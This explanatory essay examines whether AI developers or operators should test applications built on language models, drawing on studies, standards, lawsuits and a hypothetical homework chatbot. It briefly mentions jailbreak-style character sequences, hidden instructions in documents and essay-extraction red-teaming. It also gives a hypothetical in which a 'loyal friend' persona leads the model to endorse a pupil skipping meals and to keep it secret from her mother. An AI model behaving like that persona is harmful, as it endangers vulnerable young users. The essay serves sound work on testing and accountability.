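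In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly the tests of ten popular agents exercise the code around the model. In the homework chatbot, this code would include the lines that read the model's reply and decide whether to call the calculator. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines that depend on a model's output, with a range from 5% to 93%. The researchers also inserted faults into this code, and the tests caught about 34% of them. Their test generator then found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

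These tests check whether the software works, and an agent could pass all of them and still recommend a crash diet. But the result is a reason not to read too much into the 87.3% of projects with conventional tests, since a project can have tests and leave most of the relevant code untested.

*Prompting in the Wild* (2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 repositories and found that programmers mentioned only 21.9% of them in the notes that accompany each change. OpenAI advises operators to run their evaluations on every change, which is harder when nobody has noted that the prompt changed. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) adds that GitHub provides tools for checking the quality of code before a project accepts it, but no equivalent for prompts.

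### Why private tests don't show up

The homework company would probably keep its code private, so none of these studies could include it. Even if it published the code, its safety tests might be elsewhere. Microsoft suggests recording red-team findings in a shared spreadsheet, and operators that used OpenAI's evaluation platform could keep their tests there. A teacher who tests the app by posing as a pupil may leave nothing in the repository.

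An operator also has good reasons to keep its attacks secret. If the homework company published the 160 prompts it uses to extract essays, pupils could try each one, and a future model might learn the prompts from its training data. So the companies that test most seriously may publish the least. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that closed-source and enterprise agents may differ from those in their sample.

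Public tests can also overstate how much operators test, because a test file shows that somebody wrote a test, not that anyone runs it or acts on the result. Repositories keep dated histories, so a researcher could check whether a safety test existed before the product's first release. Dai and colleagues took a snapshot, which doesn't show this.

### What practitioners report

Interviews can reveal tests that operators don't publish. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products built on language models, in fields such as healthcare, law and education (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Most used models through an API, so they resemble the operators for whom developers write guidance.

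The researchers identified ten evaluation practices, ranging from informal "vibe checks" to organised programmes. OpenAI warns operators against relying on vibes, but van der Maden and colleagues defend these checks as a necessary response to unpredictable outputs and hard-to-define qualities. They mention that Google's NotebookLM team struggled to measure whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, because ordinary rating scales didn't work. An operator that relies on vibe checks may therefore have read the guidance and found it impractical. OpenAI has the stronger case on safety, because an engineer's general impression is a poor way to find a fault that appears once in 500 conversations.

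Some participants collected test results but couldn't use them, the gap that the paper's title refers to. The homework company might find 12 wrong answers about photosynthesis without knowing whether the system prompt, the textbook search or the model caused them. It could then do all the testing that the model's developer recommended and still launch with known faults.

van der Maden and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of Microsoft's own teams by Nahar and colleagues, who carried out 26 interviews and collected 332 survey responses. Manual testing took up 76.6% of the teams' effort, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Microsoft requires its customers to test "thoroughly, continuously", so it is striking that many teams inside Microsoft reported lacking the means to do so.

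*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey with 306 responses, 86 of them about agents in live use or pilot trials. It found that 74% of deployed agents relied mainly on human evaluation. It also found that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks and relied instead on expert feedback or A/B testing, which gives different users different versions and compares the results.

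These figures don't measure how many teams tested before launch. Human review could mean that an expert marks trial answers in advance or checks each reply while the product is in use. A/B testing normally takes place on live users, so the homework company would be exposing pupils to both versions. Many teams did launch to their own employees first, where mistakes would do less harm and colleagues could watch for them. This is a sensible precaution, but a homework company's employees are unlikely to include 13-year-olds like the pupils who use its product.

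Pan and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, an online course and industry events. They describe their findings as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is. People who attend a summit on agents probably test more than the average operator.

*AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seven of them (25.9%) had no explicit evaluation criteria, 19 (70.4%) relied on their software engineers to test as a side task, and 63% had low confidence in whether a model update improved their product. A company of six people would almost certainly treat testing as a side task too. Even careful engineers tend to test a product they have built with the inputs they designed it for.

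| Finding | What it counts | Adversarial testing? | Before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues: 87.3% | Projects with conventional tests | No | Unknown |
| Dai and colleagues: 5.1% | Projects with visible adversarial tests | Yes | Unknown |
| Hasan and colleagues: about 1% | Unit tests that involve prompts | Not specifically | Unknown |
| Pan and colleagues: 74% | Deployed agents evaluated mainly by people | Not specifically | Unknown |
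| *AlphaEval*: 70.4% | Companies where engineers test as a side task | Not specifically | Unknown |

None of these figures measures how many operators have read a developer's guide. The interviews by van der Maden and colleagues covered practices, challenges, changes over time, organisational factors, and tools and resources. A participant could have mentioned OpenAI's advice under tools and resources, but the researchers didn't list developers' guidance as a topic.

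### Why a failure doesn't prove that nobody tested

Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 operators tested their applications before launch, and that testing cuts the chance of failing an outside audit from 60% to 40%. The audit would then fail 120 tested applications and 420 untested ones. The chance that a given application was untested would be 70% before the audit, and a failure would raise it only to 78%. Of the 460 applications that passed, 280 would be untested.

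The overall failure rate, 54% in this example, doesn't show how many operators tested either. It would also be 54% if 900 of the 1,000 had tested, and half of those and 90% of the untested ones had failed. To estimate how many tested from the failure rate, a researcher would need to know the effect of testing on failures, which the audits of custom GPTs don't measure.

Even when an operator is known to have tested its application, the developer's guidance may not have been the reason. A school might have demanded the tests, or an engineer might have brought the habit from a previous job. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute is a rare documented exception. It tested its own chatbot by attacking it, partly to qualify for Microsoft's copyright protection. But it is only one hospital, and Microsoft was offering something valuable in return.

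### A study that would measure compliance

A direct study would start with a random sample of operators with live applications. Only the developers have complete customer lists, so they would have to draw the sample, preferably for independent researchers who would keep the answers confidential. Without confidentiality, a Microsoft customer that said it hadn't tested could be admitting a breach of contract.

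The researchers would ask each operator for its launch date and its dated test records, including prompts, replies, and the versions of the model and system prompt. They could then score the records on the six questions, such as whether the operator set a pass mark and whether it retested after a change. Commit histories and API logs could help confirm the dates. Before mentioning any document, the researchers should ask why the operator tested and which guidance it had read, because people who have just seen a list of guides are more likely to claim they used one.

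An operator without test records may still have tested, since some guidance, such as OpenAI's safety guide, doesn't advise operators to keep them. Researchers would also need to interview operators that have no records. Microsoft's copyright condition would be the easiest duty to study, because a customer that complied must have a report.

Operators who don't reply are a bigger problem. If the researchers contacted 1,000 operators and 400 replied, 300 of them with records, 75% of those who replied would have records. The share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on how many of the 600 who did not reply have records. Operators with no records have the most reason not to reply.

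The most important comparison is between operators under different rules. Researchers could make it among operators using the same model, because Microsoft and OpenAI both sell OpenAI's models, but Microsoft's code of conduct requires testing while OpenAI mostly recommends it. They would need about 385 operators in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 40% and 50% of operators having adequate records, whereas *AlphaEval* surveyed 27 companies in total.

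Azure's customers may also be larger and have compliance departments that would require testing anyway. Researchers could reduce this problem by matching operators by size and industry, and by comparing changes over time. Microsoft added "continuously" to its testing clause in February 2025. If the share of Azure operators with records of repeat tests rose from 30% to 45% over the following year, while the share among OpenAI's direct customers rose from 30% to 40%, the new wording might account for five points of Azure's 15-point rise.

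A developer could get a clearer answer by sending a random half of its new customers a short test plan before launch, sending the others only the usual links, and asking both groups for their testing records three months later. Because chance would decide who received the plan, any sizeable difference in testing would probably be due to the plan.

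## Arguments over who should carry the testing

Developers argue that operators have to test because only they know the application. Critics reply that developers are passing work to companies that know less about the model and have little control over it. Some researchers and standards bodies think operators should test if developers give them what they need to do it. A study showing that most operators skip their tests wouldn't settle whether testing should be their job.

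### The case for operator testing

In its Gemini guide, Google makes the "application owner" responsible for knowing its users and the harms the application may cause. It suggests interviewing prospective users, surveying them or watching how people use similar products. The homework company could learn from an afternoon with ten pupils that most of them start their essays at ten o'clock the night before, which Google is unlikely to learn from testing Gemini.

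Microsoft likewise argues that its own red teaming can't replace the customer's, because every application's context is unique. But it also asks customers to test the base model, and Microsoft knows far more about that model than they do.

Anthropic describes safety as a shared responsibility and expects commercial customers to "hold us accountable when our safety features are failing". A small customer has few ways to do this beyond complaining or moving to another developer, and the contract leaves the customer with most of the losses.

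An operator can know its users well and still lack the skill, money or access to test its application properly. For example, a six-person company that understands 13-year-olds may not know how language models fail.

### The critics' case

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees agreed that AI could do harm, but usually thought that someone else should deal with it. One compared himself to a man who sells pipe-making equipment to a customer who then makes gun barrels. Another, who had built translation demonstrations from ready-made parts, didn't take full responsibility for the parts and thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

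Status also affected who did the work. Engineers tended to see ethics paperwork as a chore, and teams often gave it to contractors. One contractor wrote a team's first model card, a type of document that operators rely on for warnings about what to test.

These interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, and they don't show how common such attitudes are. Widder and Nafus also weren't studying instructions to test applications. They found people passing responsibility both up and down the supply chain, so an operator can just as easily decide that safety is the developer's problem.

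Cobbe, Veale and Singh make the argument about power in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). A developer with thousands of customers barely depends on any one of them, while each customer may depend on the developer for its whole product. The developer can therefore offer a take-it-or-leave-it contract, change the model and disclaim responsibility for what happens.

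Cobbe and colleagues also describe an "accountability horizon", the point in the supply chain beyond which a company can't see. The homework company can't see how the developer trained the model, and the developer can't see what happens in the classroom, so each lacks information that a proper risk assessment needs. This weakens the developers' case, but it also rules out leaving all the testing to them.

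When the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Cobbe and colleagues warned that it could make companies far down the supply chain responsible for how someone else had trained and tested a model. Those companies would be unable to comply, so some might pretend to. A duty to test "thoroughly" could have a similar effect on a company that doesn't know what that involves for a language model.

Later work mostly extends the critique. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which poor records make it hard to trace a failure or find the company able to fix it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to evidence that software suppliers have sometimes moved risk management onto end users, and warns that this can fail when those users don't control the system. An operator without that control can know what is wrong with a model and still be unable to repair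 it.

### A duty with conditions

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) propose in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that responsibility be divided according to what each party contributed to the risk, what it knew and controlled, and what it could have prevented. The regulated business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also consider the developer's role.

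Microsoft funded this research, and the conclusion that its customers are primarily responsible is convenient for the company. But Microsoft also supports the research group of two of the three researchers behind the accountability horizon, whose work was much more critical of large cloud companies. The funding is relevant, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the argument.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each task to whoever has substantially more information or capability than others in the chain. Developers do the testing that needs direct access to the model or its training data, and give operators the information they need. Operators use that information, ask for more if necessary, and report problems to the developers.

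Governments and standards bodies have taken a similar position on security. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), the UK Government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* calls for both developers and system operators to have independent testers check their systems before release, and for developers to share the findings with operators. The UK Government says that developers who can't resolve a threat "shall" tell operators about it. Ashurst, another law firm, adds that developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

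Wired-Gov reports that in December 2025 ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard that builds on the British code. It includes a principle on testing and evaluation. Because the standard covers security, it applies to a hidden instruction in a textbook chapter, but mostly not to a chatbot that recommends a crash diet to a pupil who asked an innocent question.

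The final AI Act addresses some of the earlier criticism by placing duties on model developers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains that a developer must give specified information to a company that builds a high-risk system on its model. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also supply a standard documentation form. To get anything more, the company needs a written agreement with the developer. A bank might be able to negotiate one, but a six-person company probably couldn't.

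These texts are mainly about information, but operators also need notice of changes, affordable tools and permission to attack their own products. OpenAI already gives notice before it withdraws a model, and Microsoft's code of conduct has an exception for testing. Longpre and colleagues' proposed safe harbour would give similar permission to independent researchers.

A conditional duty also has a weakness, because somebody has to decide when the developer has supplied enough information. An operator that never tested could complain that the model card was too short. One way to avoid this is to make the duty conditional only for tests that depend on the developer's information. The homework company, for example, doesn't need the developer's results to check whether its chatbot knows a school's rules.

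### A wrong school policy

Suppose a school accepts homework up to two days late without penalty, but the chatbot tells a pupil that late work scores zero, so she doesn't hand hers in. The developer couldn't have found this fault, because the same answer would be correct at another school. The company can find it by comparing the chatbot's replies with the school's handbook, and can probably fix it by adding the right page to the chatbot's documents.

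The test should include individual cases as well as the general rule. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a chatbot can describe a policy correctly and still misapply it to a particular person. A tester could ask about a pupil who was ill on Monday and has a note from her father.

This failure is the best example for the developers' argument, but it also extends the argument beyond what they claim. If the company sells to 40 schools, it doesn't know their rules either. It makes more sense for each school to supply ten questions with the correct answers, and for the company to run them, than for teachers to do the testing. The company would then be asking the schools for the same kind of help it needs from the developer.

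### A weakness in every application on the model

Suppose that a strange sequence of characters makes the model ignore its safety training, and that it turns up by accident in one conversation in 20,000. If the developer runs 200 test conversations, it has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If 500 operators each run 200, about five of them will see it. Each will probably dismiss it as bad luck, because none knows about the other four.

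The developer is in a much better position. It can run a larger test, search the model for such sequences directly, or connect the five reports if operators send them. It can also repair the model once for everyone. An operator can add a filter, and one that has downloaded the model can try to retrain it, but neither fix removes the fault from anyone else's application.

Making every operator look for the same fault is also wasteful. If 500 operators each spent a hypothetical $3,000, the total would be $1.5 million, and most of them would find nothing. Shared faults may be common. In Rodriguez and colleagues' audit, most of the custom GPTs that failed did so on requests that ordinary GPT-4 also failed.

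The critics' case is strongest for faults in the developer's own service. Cobbe and colleagues note that a fault in an AI service passes to the applications that use it, and that customers may struggle to trace its source. If the developer already knows about the fault and says nothing, telling operators to test their applications is a poor substitute for telling them what is wrong.

### A harmful reply that only the persona produces

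The company thinks pupils would enjoy a friendlier chatbot, so it adds a persona called Max to the system prompt. Max is a loyal older friend who never takes the adults' side. A 13-year-old writes that her mother keeps making her eat breakfast. Max agrees that skipping it is her choice and offers to keep it secret. Without the persona, the same model suggests she talk to an adult she trusts.

Reed and colleagues include this kind of problem among the reasons a business may not know about a risk. Suppliers sometimes keep what they know confidential, and sometimes they don't know about the risk themselves. Other risks come from how separate parts interact and appear only when someone uses the finished system. The developer can't test Max because it has never seen him.

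The company can work out whether the Max persona is causing the harmful replies by sending the same 100 messages to the model alone, to the chatbot without the persona and to the finished chatbot. If it gets 0, 0 and 7 harmful replies respectively, it should rewrite the persona. If it gets 6, 6 and 7, the main problem is the model, and the company should report it to the developer.

The company could fix this fault by deleting the line about never taking the adults' side, or the developer could fix it by training the model to stay careful whatever character it is playing. The developer could also test the model with, say, 50 common personas and publish the kinds that cause trouble. If it had warned about loyal friends, the company would have known what to test.

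| Failure | Who can realistically find it before launch? | Who can repair it? | What does the tester need from others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong school policy | The operator | The operator | The school's current rules |
| Weakness in every application | Mostly the developer | The developer; operators can only work around it | Reports from operators |
| Harmful reply under the persona | The operator | Either | The developer's results for similar personas, and permission to test |

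The conditional view fits all three cases best. The developers' argument holds for the school policy and most of the persona failure, but it is a poor reason for operators to spend money looking for the shared weakness.

### Who pays when neither tests

The pupil bears the harm first. Whether she or her family can recover anything depends partly on whom a court will hold responsible.

Whoever put the chatbot in front of her would probably be responsible for the wrong school policy. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer incorrect information about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible. According to the article, English courts will probably take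 a similar approach, but responsibility remains unsettled where another company supplies the AI.

One American case suggests that suppliers may have to defend lawsuits over applications they don't operate. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026), an opinion piece, recounts how a Florida mother sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with an AI companion. Google didn't operate the chatbot, but the complaint alleged that it had contributed technology and support. The judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims against Google. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case set no precedent.

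European victims may have a harder time in court. Lagodinsky and Vogelezang (2026), in *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*, complain that the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. They say this leaves a "legal vacuum". That is probably too strong, since they also describe the burden of proof victims would face if they sued. Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, is arguing for new rules.

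Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through five kinds of decision: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken after launch. He argues that being unable to predict every output doesn't excuse a known kind of failure, according to *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* in The Brighter Side of News. Under this approach, the homework company would be responsible for creating Max, and the developer might be responsible if it knew that its model became careless when playing a friend. This is an academic proposal that no court has to follow.

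A fair division of blame is of limited use to the injured person if one of the parties at fault can't pay. If a court awarded a pupil's family $2 million against the homework company, and the company had $150,000 and no insurance, most of the award would go unpaid unless the developer was also liable. That risk is a better reason to hold developers partly responsible than any general claim that they are richer.

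### Whether developers profit from the duty

Some developers that tell operators to test their applications also sell testing tools and services. OpenAI offers enterprise customers a managed red-teaming service and agreed to buy Promptfoo, while Microsoft sells evaluations through Foundry. These developers have a commercial reason to recommend more testing, or the kind of testing that their own products perform.

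Cobbe and colleagues describe a similar conflict in another market. Companies that sell workplace sensors may also sell monitoring software that uses the data, and a customer that can't judge its own needs may buy unnecessary software. Some people Widder and Nafus interviewed spoke openly of "responsible AI" as a way to win sales. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists inflated scores and evaluators' conflicts of interest among the problems that motivated it.

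Free tools such as Promptfoo's open-source version lower the cost of testing but leave the company with most of it, because somebody still has to read the results. If a teacher spends three minutes on each of 500 replies, that takes 25 hours, or $1,500 at a hypothetical rate of $60 an hour. Generating the replies might cost $5 at a cent each, so the developer doesn't make much from a small operator's tests. A profit motive is more plausible for the enterprise services.

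A developer's influence over the choice of tests may matter more than the money. A developer's tool could include hundreds of tests for badly written system prompts and very few for weaknesses in the developer's model. Few six-person companies will read the code to check. Operators can reduce the risk by also using someone else's tool, and developers can help by accepting any suitable method, as Microsoft does in its copyright conditions.

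A developer's advice to test can be sound even if the developer profits from the testing. Somebody had to test Max before it talked to a 13-year-old, whoever sold the software. The objection about profit is stronger when applications share a weakness, because a developer could end up charging 500 operators to look for a fault in its own model.
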